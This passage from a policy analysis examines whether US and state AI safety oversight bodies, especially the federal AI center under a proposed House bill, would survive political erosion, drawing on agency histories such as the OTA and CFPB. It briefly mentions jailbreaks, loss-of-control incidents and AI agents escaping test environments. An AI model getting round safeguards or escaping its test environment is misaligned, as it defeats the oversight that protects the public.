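| Draft of June 2026 | Probably unenforceable for three years | Address and disclose catastrophic risk | Displacement, possibly temporary |
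| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Overridden in three areas | Similar duties, plus audits | Displacement |
| Trahan's plan of November 2026 | Stay where they protect more | Apply as well | Layering where the state law is stronger |

The June draft would stop state enforcement for three years, so its time limit does not make it layering. New York's office might also lose its staff during that time, and the state would then have to rebuild it.

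Which prediction is right depends on the label. Mahoney and Thelen's table would be correct if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced, and Hacker's would be correct under Trahan's floor. Congress has so far made neither kind of change to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, so the only outcome to explain is a delay.

Replacing California's and New York's laws with the FRONTIER Act would not necessarily erode oversight, because neither state has provisions as strong as the bill's. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require yearly compliance audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation per day for breaking the transparency and verification rules, and $10 million per violation per day for violating an emergency order. The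 bill also counts a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

However, the federal rules would be easier to weaken from inside. An official appointed by the commerce secretary would run the system and could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. State attorneys general could opt in to help enforce the law, but under the bill's rules on outside verification, a suit by the federal attorney general would bar or pause a state's suit over the same violations. A federal attorney general who wanted to shield a company could sue first and proceed slowly.

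States would keep their general laws even under the FRONTIER Act. On 15 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026)). SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and ordinary consumer protection laws also forbid them if they deceive a company's customers. Claims under those laws would be a poor substitute for SB 53's reports, because an attorney general who relies on general law usually learns of a danger only after something has gone wrong.

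## Whether a statute would protect the US center

California's and New York's laws are hard to repeal because repeal takes a vote of the legislature. No statute establishes the US center. Since 2025, officials have rewritten its mission, halted most of its public reports and asked its leaders to report informally to the White House, all without a vote in Congress. On 25 June 2026, the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would establish the center in law. The record of older American agencies suggests that such a law would protect the center's existence much better than its work.

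### What the House bill requires

Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who also co-wrote the preemption drafts, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) on 18 June with one Democrat and three other Republicans. The House Science Committee then worked from a revised text, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The revised text would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032.

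| Subject | What the text requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The commerce secretary must establish the center inside NIST within 60 days | Nothing, until the law expires after five years |
| Director | The Commerce Department must appoint one within three months | Who it is, how long they serve and why they can be dismissed |
| Security | Evaluate and improve defences against misuse, including seven named threats such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | How much of this work to do |
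| Access to models | Set up a process for voluntary testing agreements | Whether any company signs one |
| Evaluations | Assess systems from American developers and from rival countries | How many, how thoroughly and in what proportion |
| Scope | Define the "covered" AI systems within 180 days | The definition, which the director can update |
| Publication | Nothing | The director "may" publish evaluations |
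| Reporting | Send two congressional committees a yearly report on budget, goals and staffing gaps | Whether the report includes any test results |

The last duty listed is to take any other action the director considers necessary for the center's activities, which include measuring risks to national and economic security and supporting American leadership in AI. A director could cite this text to justify spending most of the budget on promoting American AI, though the center would still have to evaluate some models.

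The row on publication matters most because of the halt in June 2026. The center's current mission does not mention publication, but the bill would explicitly let the director choose whether to publish. A future halt would therefore be easier to defend legally than the first one was.

The center also could not publish information from a developer without the developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the developer's related activities. This would encourage developers to share more, but if the center's staff learned from confidential documents that a model was dangerous, California's attorney general could not use those documents to enforce SB 53. The text is unclear on whether the center's own test results count as information from the developer when the center's staff needed special access to obtain them.

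Other clauses would strengthen the center. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. But the bill would not require anyone to follow the director's advice, and it states that it gives the director no power to make or enforce rules.

Before approving the bill, the House Science Committee adopted three amendments by voice vote, covering standards for AI agents, research into explaining how models work, and trends in AI systems that carry out AI research by themselves. These subjects are closer to the problem of losing control of AI than anything in the mission that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the center in 2025.

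### Scoring the bill

The table compares the center's scores from January 2025 with its scores if the bill became law.

| Question | January 2025 | Under the bill | Reason for the new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose consent is needed to end it? | 0 | 2 | Congress's and normally the president's, until the law expires |
| Who controls money and appointments? | 0 | 0 | Congress votes the money yearly, and the department picks the director |
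| Do veto holders defend it? | 0 | 1 | The committee was unanimous but postponed the question of money |
| Does the text impose duties? | 1 | 1 | It requires evaluations but fixes no number |
| Are there numerical triggers? | 2 | 2 | None for testing a model |
| Are the key terms narrow? | 2 | 2 | The director defines the most important one |
| Are there deadlines? | 2 | 1 | For setting up the center, but not for any evaluation |

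Veto power would rise from 0 to 3 out of 6, but discretion would fall only from 7 to 6 out of 8. The point for defenders comes from the supporters the center had already gained in Congress by mid-2026, not from the bill.

In Mahoney and Thelen's table, a statute changes the main threat from conversion to drift if its duties are open to interpretation, as most of these are, or to layering if they are precise. Hacker's earlier table is less comforting, because it predicts further conversion for a well-protected body with open duties.

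Hacker's forecast seems better for the duty to evaluate models, as it did for the EU AI Office's power to do so. Members of Congress would have no vote on whether the director tests ten American models a year or one. They could hold hearings or withhold money, but questions from legislators don't always bring a quick result, as the center's halted reports show.

The bill also contains precise numbers that could cause drift. It authorises $20 million every year with no adjustment for inflation, so the funding could lose value as the minimum wage does. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, the 2032 amount would be worth about $17 million in 2027 money, while AI companies would probably be releasing more models to test.

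The bill would also limit the number of specially paid experts. The commerce secretary could hire scientists and engineers outside normal civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's, but could appoint no more than 15 people "under this subsection". The same subsection covers the center's ordinary employees, so read literally, the cap could apply to the entire staff, although the sponsors presumably meant only the experts. Even if it covers only the experts, the British institute has several times as many technical specialists.

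The expiry date may be the bill's biggest weakness. For five years, opponents would have to pass a law to end the center. After that, its legal protection would lapse unless supporters passed a renewal, which opponents could block. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, it would expire on 1 March 2032, seven months before the last year of authorised funding ended. A commerce secretary could keep the center open after that date, but would again be free to close it.

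### The money that the committee postponed

An authorisation permits spending, but the money comes from a separate appropriation, which Congress normally has to pass every year. Obernolte called his own bill's $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew it, explaining that nobody yet knew how much the center needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew an amendment to remove the cap on experts, for much the same reason.

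In the *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, endorsed the amendments to raise the authorisation and thought the amount might need to be higher still. But he told colleagues to avoid anything that might hold up the bill later, Roll Call reported. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew a further amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans. The center was relying partly on a government loan that year.

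The committee agreed unanimously that the center should exist but left its size for later. This is a common way to reach agreement, and the members may well have meant to return to the subject. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how hard they would fight for the center's budget.

The administration had meanwhile asked for more money than the bill would authorise. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the center's funding at $11 million and the request for fiscal 2027 at $28 million. The request came from the president who had revoked the policy behind the center, and within weeks his officials halted its public reports on AI models. The stated purposes of the increase include global adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance", along with tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats. More money could therefore help convert the center to commercial aims as well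 as strengthen its testing.

Alongside the increase, the same request proposed cutting funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, or by about 14 per cent. The House's draft spending bill included $725.4 million for them. The center depends on those laboratories for administrative support and some technical expertise, so its own budget line doesn't show all the resources it could gain or lose.

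The wording of an appropriation matters as much as the amount. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 agreement, in which Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work overall, but "up to" $10 million to the center. Because "up to" sets only a maximum, officials could have given the center much less than $10 million without departing from the instruction.

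### Prospects after the elections

In late August, two months after the committee's vote, the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk listed no roll-call vote on the bill. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Republicans will then lose control of the House, but the Democrats on the Science Committee also voted for the bill and could easily reintroduce it.

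Legislators have put the center into several other bills. The April text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu, has a subtitle on the center. So does the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June draft that would also preempt state laws. Putting the center and preemption in the same bill gives members who dislike preemption a reason to oppose a center they would otherwise support. The separate House bill avoids that problem.

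The closest Senate equivalent is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (February 2026). According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), the bill, by Indiana Republican Todd Young, would write the center into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, co-sponsored it.

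By October Cantwell wanted a much larger role for NIST, which under her framework would set safety standards for frontier models, covering dangers such as AI agents that escape their test environments. Government testers and outside groups would examine the models continuously, independent auditors would check that developers complied, and developers would have to report serious incidents. The framework contains no legislative text, and an aide told Roll Call that penalties would be settled in negotiations. The framework would turn NIST from an adviser into something closer to a regulator, which would give the center more power but also give companies more reason to fight it.

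John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on an AI bill without Cantwell. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, wanted a role for "independent judges" of AI safety and a way to deal with the differences among state laws. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One senator's objection is enough to stop a fast-tracked bill, so this doesn't show how many senators opposed the two bills.

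Support for some kind of law seemed to grow after the elections. Two days later, Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). On 19 November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded an AI safety caucus (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Its co-chair George Whitesides had written the June amendment on AI systems that do AI research.

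The center's budget was also unresolved. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, notes that the temporary law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026. The foundation warned that without stronger safeguards, the administration could still delay or redirect money meant for science agencies. A permanent statute for the center would not by itself prevent the administration from doing so.

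### A statute without a budget

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology from the 1970s to 1995. Its history is probably the best warning for the center's supporters, because it was a small technical body with no power over companies and a budget similar to the one in the House bill. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the office, required it to give early indications of the benefits and harms of new technologies, and gave it a governing board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties.

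The office would have scored well for formal protection on the questions used for AI bodies. Both chambers and the president had to agree to repeal its statute, and its board gave members of both parties a stake in its work. The office also had fairly high discretion, because the act did not set a number of reports or list the technologies to study. Mahoney and Thelen's table would have predicted drift, while Hacker's would have predicted conversion.

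Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink government, and cutting Congress's own staff was an easy way to show they meant it. In 1995 the House voted to keep a smaller version of the office, but the Senate did not agree, and the final spending law paid only for closing it. The office shut that September. It had 143 full-time staff and a yearly budget of about $22 million, more than twice that in today's money.

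Congress never repealed the 1972 act, which is still in the United States Code, with its board and list of duties, more than thirty years after the last employee left. By Mahoney and Thelen's four questions this looks like drift, although no gradual change in circumstances caused it. Legislators removed the staff within a year, while the need for advice on technology remained.

The statute failed to protect the office mainly because its funding had to be approved each year. The office's defenders could have blocked a repeal in either chamber, but they needed both chambers to vote for money to keep it open. The veto points that protected the act from repeal therefore also allowed either chamber to close the office by refusing to fund it.

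The political scientist Bruce Bimber gave another explanation in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). The office served committees led by both parties, so it learned to avoid taking sides. That made its reports credible but also meant that few members depended on the office enough to fight for it. The US center has a similar problem. Its evaluations help many officials and companies a little, and no large group would lose much if the evaluations stopped.

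The surviving statute made a revival easier, because Congress could reopen the office with an appropriation and would not have to design it again. In 2019 the House proposed $6 million for this, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, began doing technology assessments in the early 2000s and set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Some of the lost capacity therefore returned, though in a different organisation and after a long gap.

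A statute also doesn't guarantee that a body will open. Congress created the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents, in 1990, but the board did not begin work until 1998 because successive administrations and Congresses left it without members or money. Once it was running, the annual budget process helped protect it. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing the board, but Congress kept funding it. Annual funding is therefore dangerous mainly for a body with few active supporters, because determined allies on the appropriations committees can keep a body open despite a hostile president.

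### Money outside the yearly budget

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau should have been safe from the problem that closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the bureau in 2010, after the financial crisis, to enforce rules on mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. Its long, detailed statute requires it, for example, to run a complaints system and to have offices for fair lending, members of the armed forces and older people.

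The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual appropriations. Its director requests whatever is "reasonably necessary", up to a limit that the 2010 law set at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The Supreme Court upheld this funding by seven votes to two in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). By the questions used here, there was a strong case for classifying the bureau as high in veto power and low in discretion. Mahoney and Thelen would predict layering under those conditions, and Hacker would predict drift.

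The bureau's weak point was its director, whom presidents could dismiss at will because of an earlier Supreme Court decision. Trump dismissed the director in February 2025, and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting head. Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no new money for the next quarter, closed its headquarters and ordered staff to stop most work. The bureau dropped several lawsuits it had brought against financial companies. Under an internal memo in April, the bureau was to conduct half as many examinations of companies as before.

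That month the bureau also sent dismissal notices to about 1,480 of its roughly 1,700 employees. The employees' union and several other groups had already sued to stop the bureau's closure, in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*.

| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | District court | Barred officials from dismantling the bureau while the case continued |
| Early April 2025 | Appeals court | Allowed dismissals of employees whom the bureau did not need for its legal duties |
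| Late April 2025 | Appeals court | Restored the ban on mass dismissals after the bureau tried to keep only about 200 people |
| August 2025 | Three appeals judges, by two to one | Found that the district court had lacked authority to block the closure, but left the ban in place during further appeals |
| December 2025 | Full appeals court | Set aside the August ruling and agreed to hear the case again |
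| December 2025 | District court | Ruled that the bureau had to keep seeking money from the Federal Reserve |

The statute requires the Federal Reserve to pay the bureau from its "combined earnings". In November 2025, government lawyers made a new argument that this meant profits, which the Federal Reserve had not been making, and concluded that it could not lawfully fund the bureau. In the last ruling, the judge rejected this reading, and in January 2026 Vought requested $145 million. Officials had attempted conversion by reinterpreting two words in a long and precise law, and the law's length would not have predicted this.

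Congress also lowered the bureau's funding limit in the tax and spending law of July 2025, from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent, which cut the most the bureau could request by about 46 per cent. Senate Republicans had first proposed zero. Republicans used the budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, so Democrats could not block the change as they might have blocked an ordinary repeal. The change was a displacement of one rule in a statute that otherwise stayed in force.

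Independence from yearly appropriations made the bureau vulnerable in an unexpected way. Congress could not earmark money for particular parts of it each year, as it did for the Chemical Safety Board, and the bureau's income depended on one official's request. When that official wanted to shrink the bureau, he could start by not requesting money.

The detailed statute still made a difference, because its long list of required offices and services gave the judges more to measure the cuts against. In early April 2025 the appeals court tied dismissals to the duties in the law, which in effect gave the bureau a minimum staff. Up to early 2026 the court rulings kept most of its employees on the payroll, although many had little work to do.

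The House bill would provide much weaker grounds for defending the US center in court. It requires evaluations but doesn't set a number, so an official could keep a handful of staff, test one model and plausibly claim to have complied. It is also unclear who could sue. Groups that relied on the bureau's services were among those who challenged its closure, but the center's work benefits the public in general, which American courts rarely accept as grounds for a lawsuit.

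### How often agencies close

These cases are unusual, and looking only at famous fights would exaggerate the danger. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count of how long American agencies last. Of the 175 federal organisations he identified as existing in 1923, 148 (85 per cent) still existed in 1973, a loss of about one in 300 each year.

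Kaufman's method missed many failures because he compared two dates fifty years apart. An agency that opened in 1935 and closed in 1946 appears in neither count. His 1923 sample also included many organisations that had already survived their first difficult years.

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis tracked the agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62 per cent had closed by the end of that period. Political turnover was one of the main causes. Agencies were more likely to be closed when people who opposed them came to power. This finding fits American AI policy in 2025 better than the old idea that government bodies last for ever.

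By a rough calculation, Lewis's result implies a yearly closure rate more than ten times the one implied by Kaufman's figures. The calculation assumes that Lewis's agencies had been at risk of closure for 25 years on average, which would be about right if the government created them at an even pace. A constant yearly risk of about 3.8 per cent would then close 62 per cent of them, and about 18 per cent of new agencies would close within five years. But Daniel Carpenter and Lewis found in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that the risk first rises with an agency's age and later falls, so the early years may be more dangerous than the average suggests.

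The evidence on statutes is less direct. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis examined 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995 and found that those created by executive action were significantly less insulated from the president than those created by legislation. Insulating features include a location outside the main departments, a board instead of a single head, fixed terms and a required balance of parties. In a 2004 article on the durability of insulated agencies, Lewis found that such features help agencies survive.

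Together, these findings suggest that agencies created by statute last longer partly because legislators tend to protect them in other ways. The House bill would give the center few of these protections. The center would have no board, and its director would have no fixed term. The director would work inside NIST, under a commerce secretary whom the president can fire at will. The center might therefore gain less from a statute than the average agency.

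Even if bodies backed by a statute last longer, the statute may not be the reason. Congress is more likely to pass a law for a body that already has strong supporters, and those supporters might have kept it alive without one. To separate the effect of the law from the effect of the support, researchers would need to compare agencies with similar support but different legal forms, and such pairs are rare.

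In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programmes, rather than organisations, created between 1971 and 2003. They found that the party make-up of later Congresses strongly affected how long programmes lasted and how much money they received. A programme is at greater risk of being cut or ended when the Congress deciding its budget differs politically from the one that created it. Because they measured spending as well as survival, their results can capture some losses that an organisation survives.

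### Survival without the work

Survival data capture only part of erosion. In early 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would have counted as a survivor because it still had a statute, an acting director and employees, although it had abandoned a large share of its enforcement. The US center would also count as a survivor, unless a researcher treated each new name as a new organisation, in which case it would count as two closures.

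The Merit Systems Protection Board is a clearer example. It hears appeals from federal employees who have been dismissed or disciplined, and needs at least two of its three members to decide them. From January 2017 to March 2022 it had too few members, and thousands of cases piled up. Its budget continued and its staff kept preparing cases, but it could not do its main job of deciding them. Funding could not fix this because only the president and the Senate could fill the empty seats.

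Counting closures can also overstate erosion, because a successor sometimes takes over the work. Lewis's 62 per cent could therefore be higher or lower than the true rate of erosion. For AI safety bodies, more useful measures would be the number of evaluators, the number of models tested before release, and the share of results that the body publishes. Researchers would not have to wait fifty years to collect these figures, but governments keep some of them secret.

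### Money and staff as a third predictor

The scoring questions in the earlier cases reasonably put control of money under veto power, since whoever can refuse a budget can stop an institution from working. But the veto points that protect a statute can also block a yearly budget. Counting both as the same strength would have given the Office of Technology Assessment a reassuring score a year before it closed.

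It helps to ask what must happen for a body's money to keep coming.

| Body | What has to happen | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Congress votes the money each year | Either chamber |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | The director asks the Federal Reserve | The director, unless a court steps in |
| US center, now or under the House bill | Congress votes the money and NIST passes it on | Either chamber; officials too, if the wording is "up to" |
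| New York's AI office | Developers pay its costs | Probably nobody without a new state law |

This part of funding can still count as veto power if the score depends on what happens when nobody acts. New York's office would then score well and the other three poorly, whatever their statutes say about abolition.

The amount of funding works better as a third predictor, because neither veto points nor discretion captures it. The British institute and the US center both depend on decisions by the executive, but the British institute has far more money. This difference affects how many models each can examine and how many experts each can keep when companies offer higher pay.

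Money also differs from the other two conditions in that it helps to predict how much capacity an institution will lose, but is little help in predicting which kind of change the institution will undergo.

Adding a predictor makes any theory fit its cases more easily, so an analyst needs a measure of a body's resources that can be recorded before the outcome is known. One candidate is the number of technical staff per developer the body is supposed to examine. Funding in dollars is less useful because salaries differ between countries and some bodies receive computing power or staff for free.

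A bigger budget under the House bill would pay for more evaluations, but the director could still keep them secret. The administration ordered the US center to stop publishing reports while asking Congress to more than double the center's funding. A clause requiring the director to publish each evaluation within ninety days, with an exception for security and trade secrets, would address the secrecy more directly.
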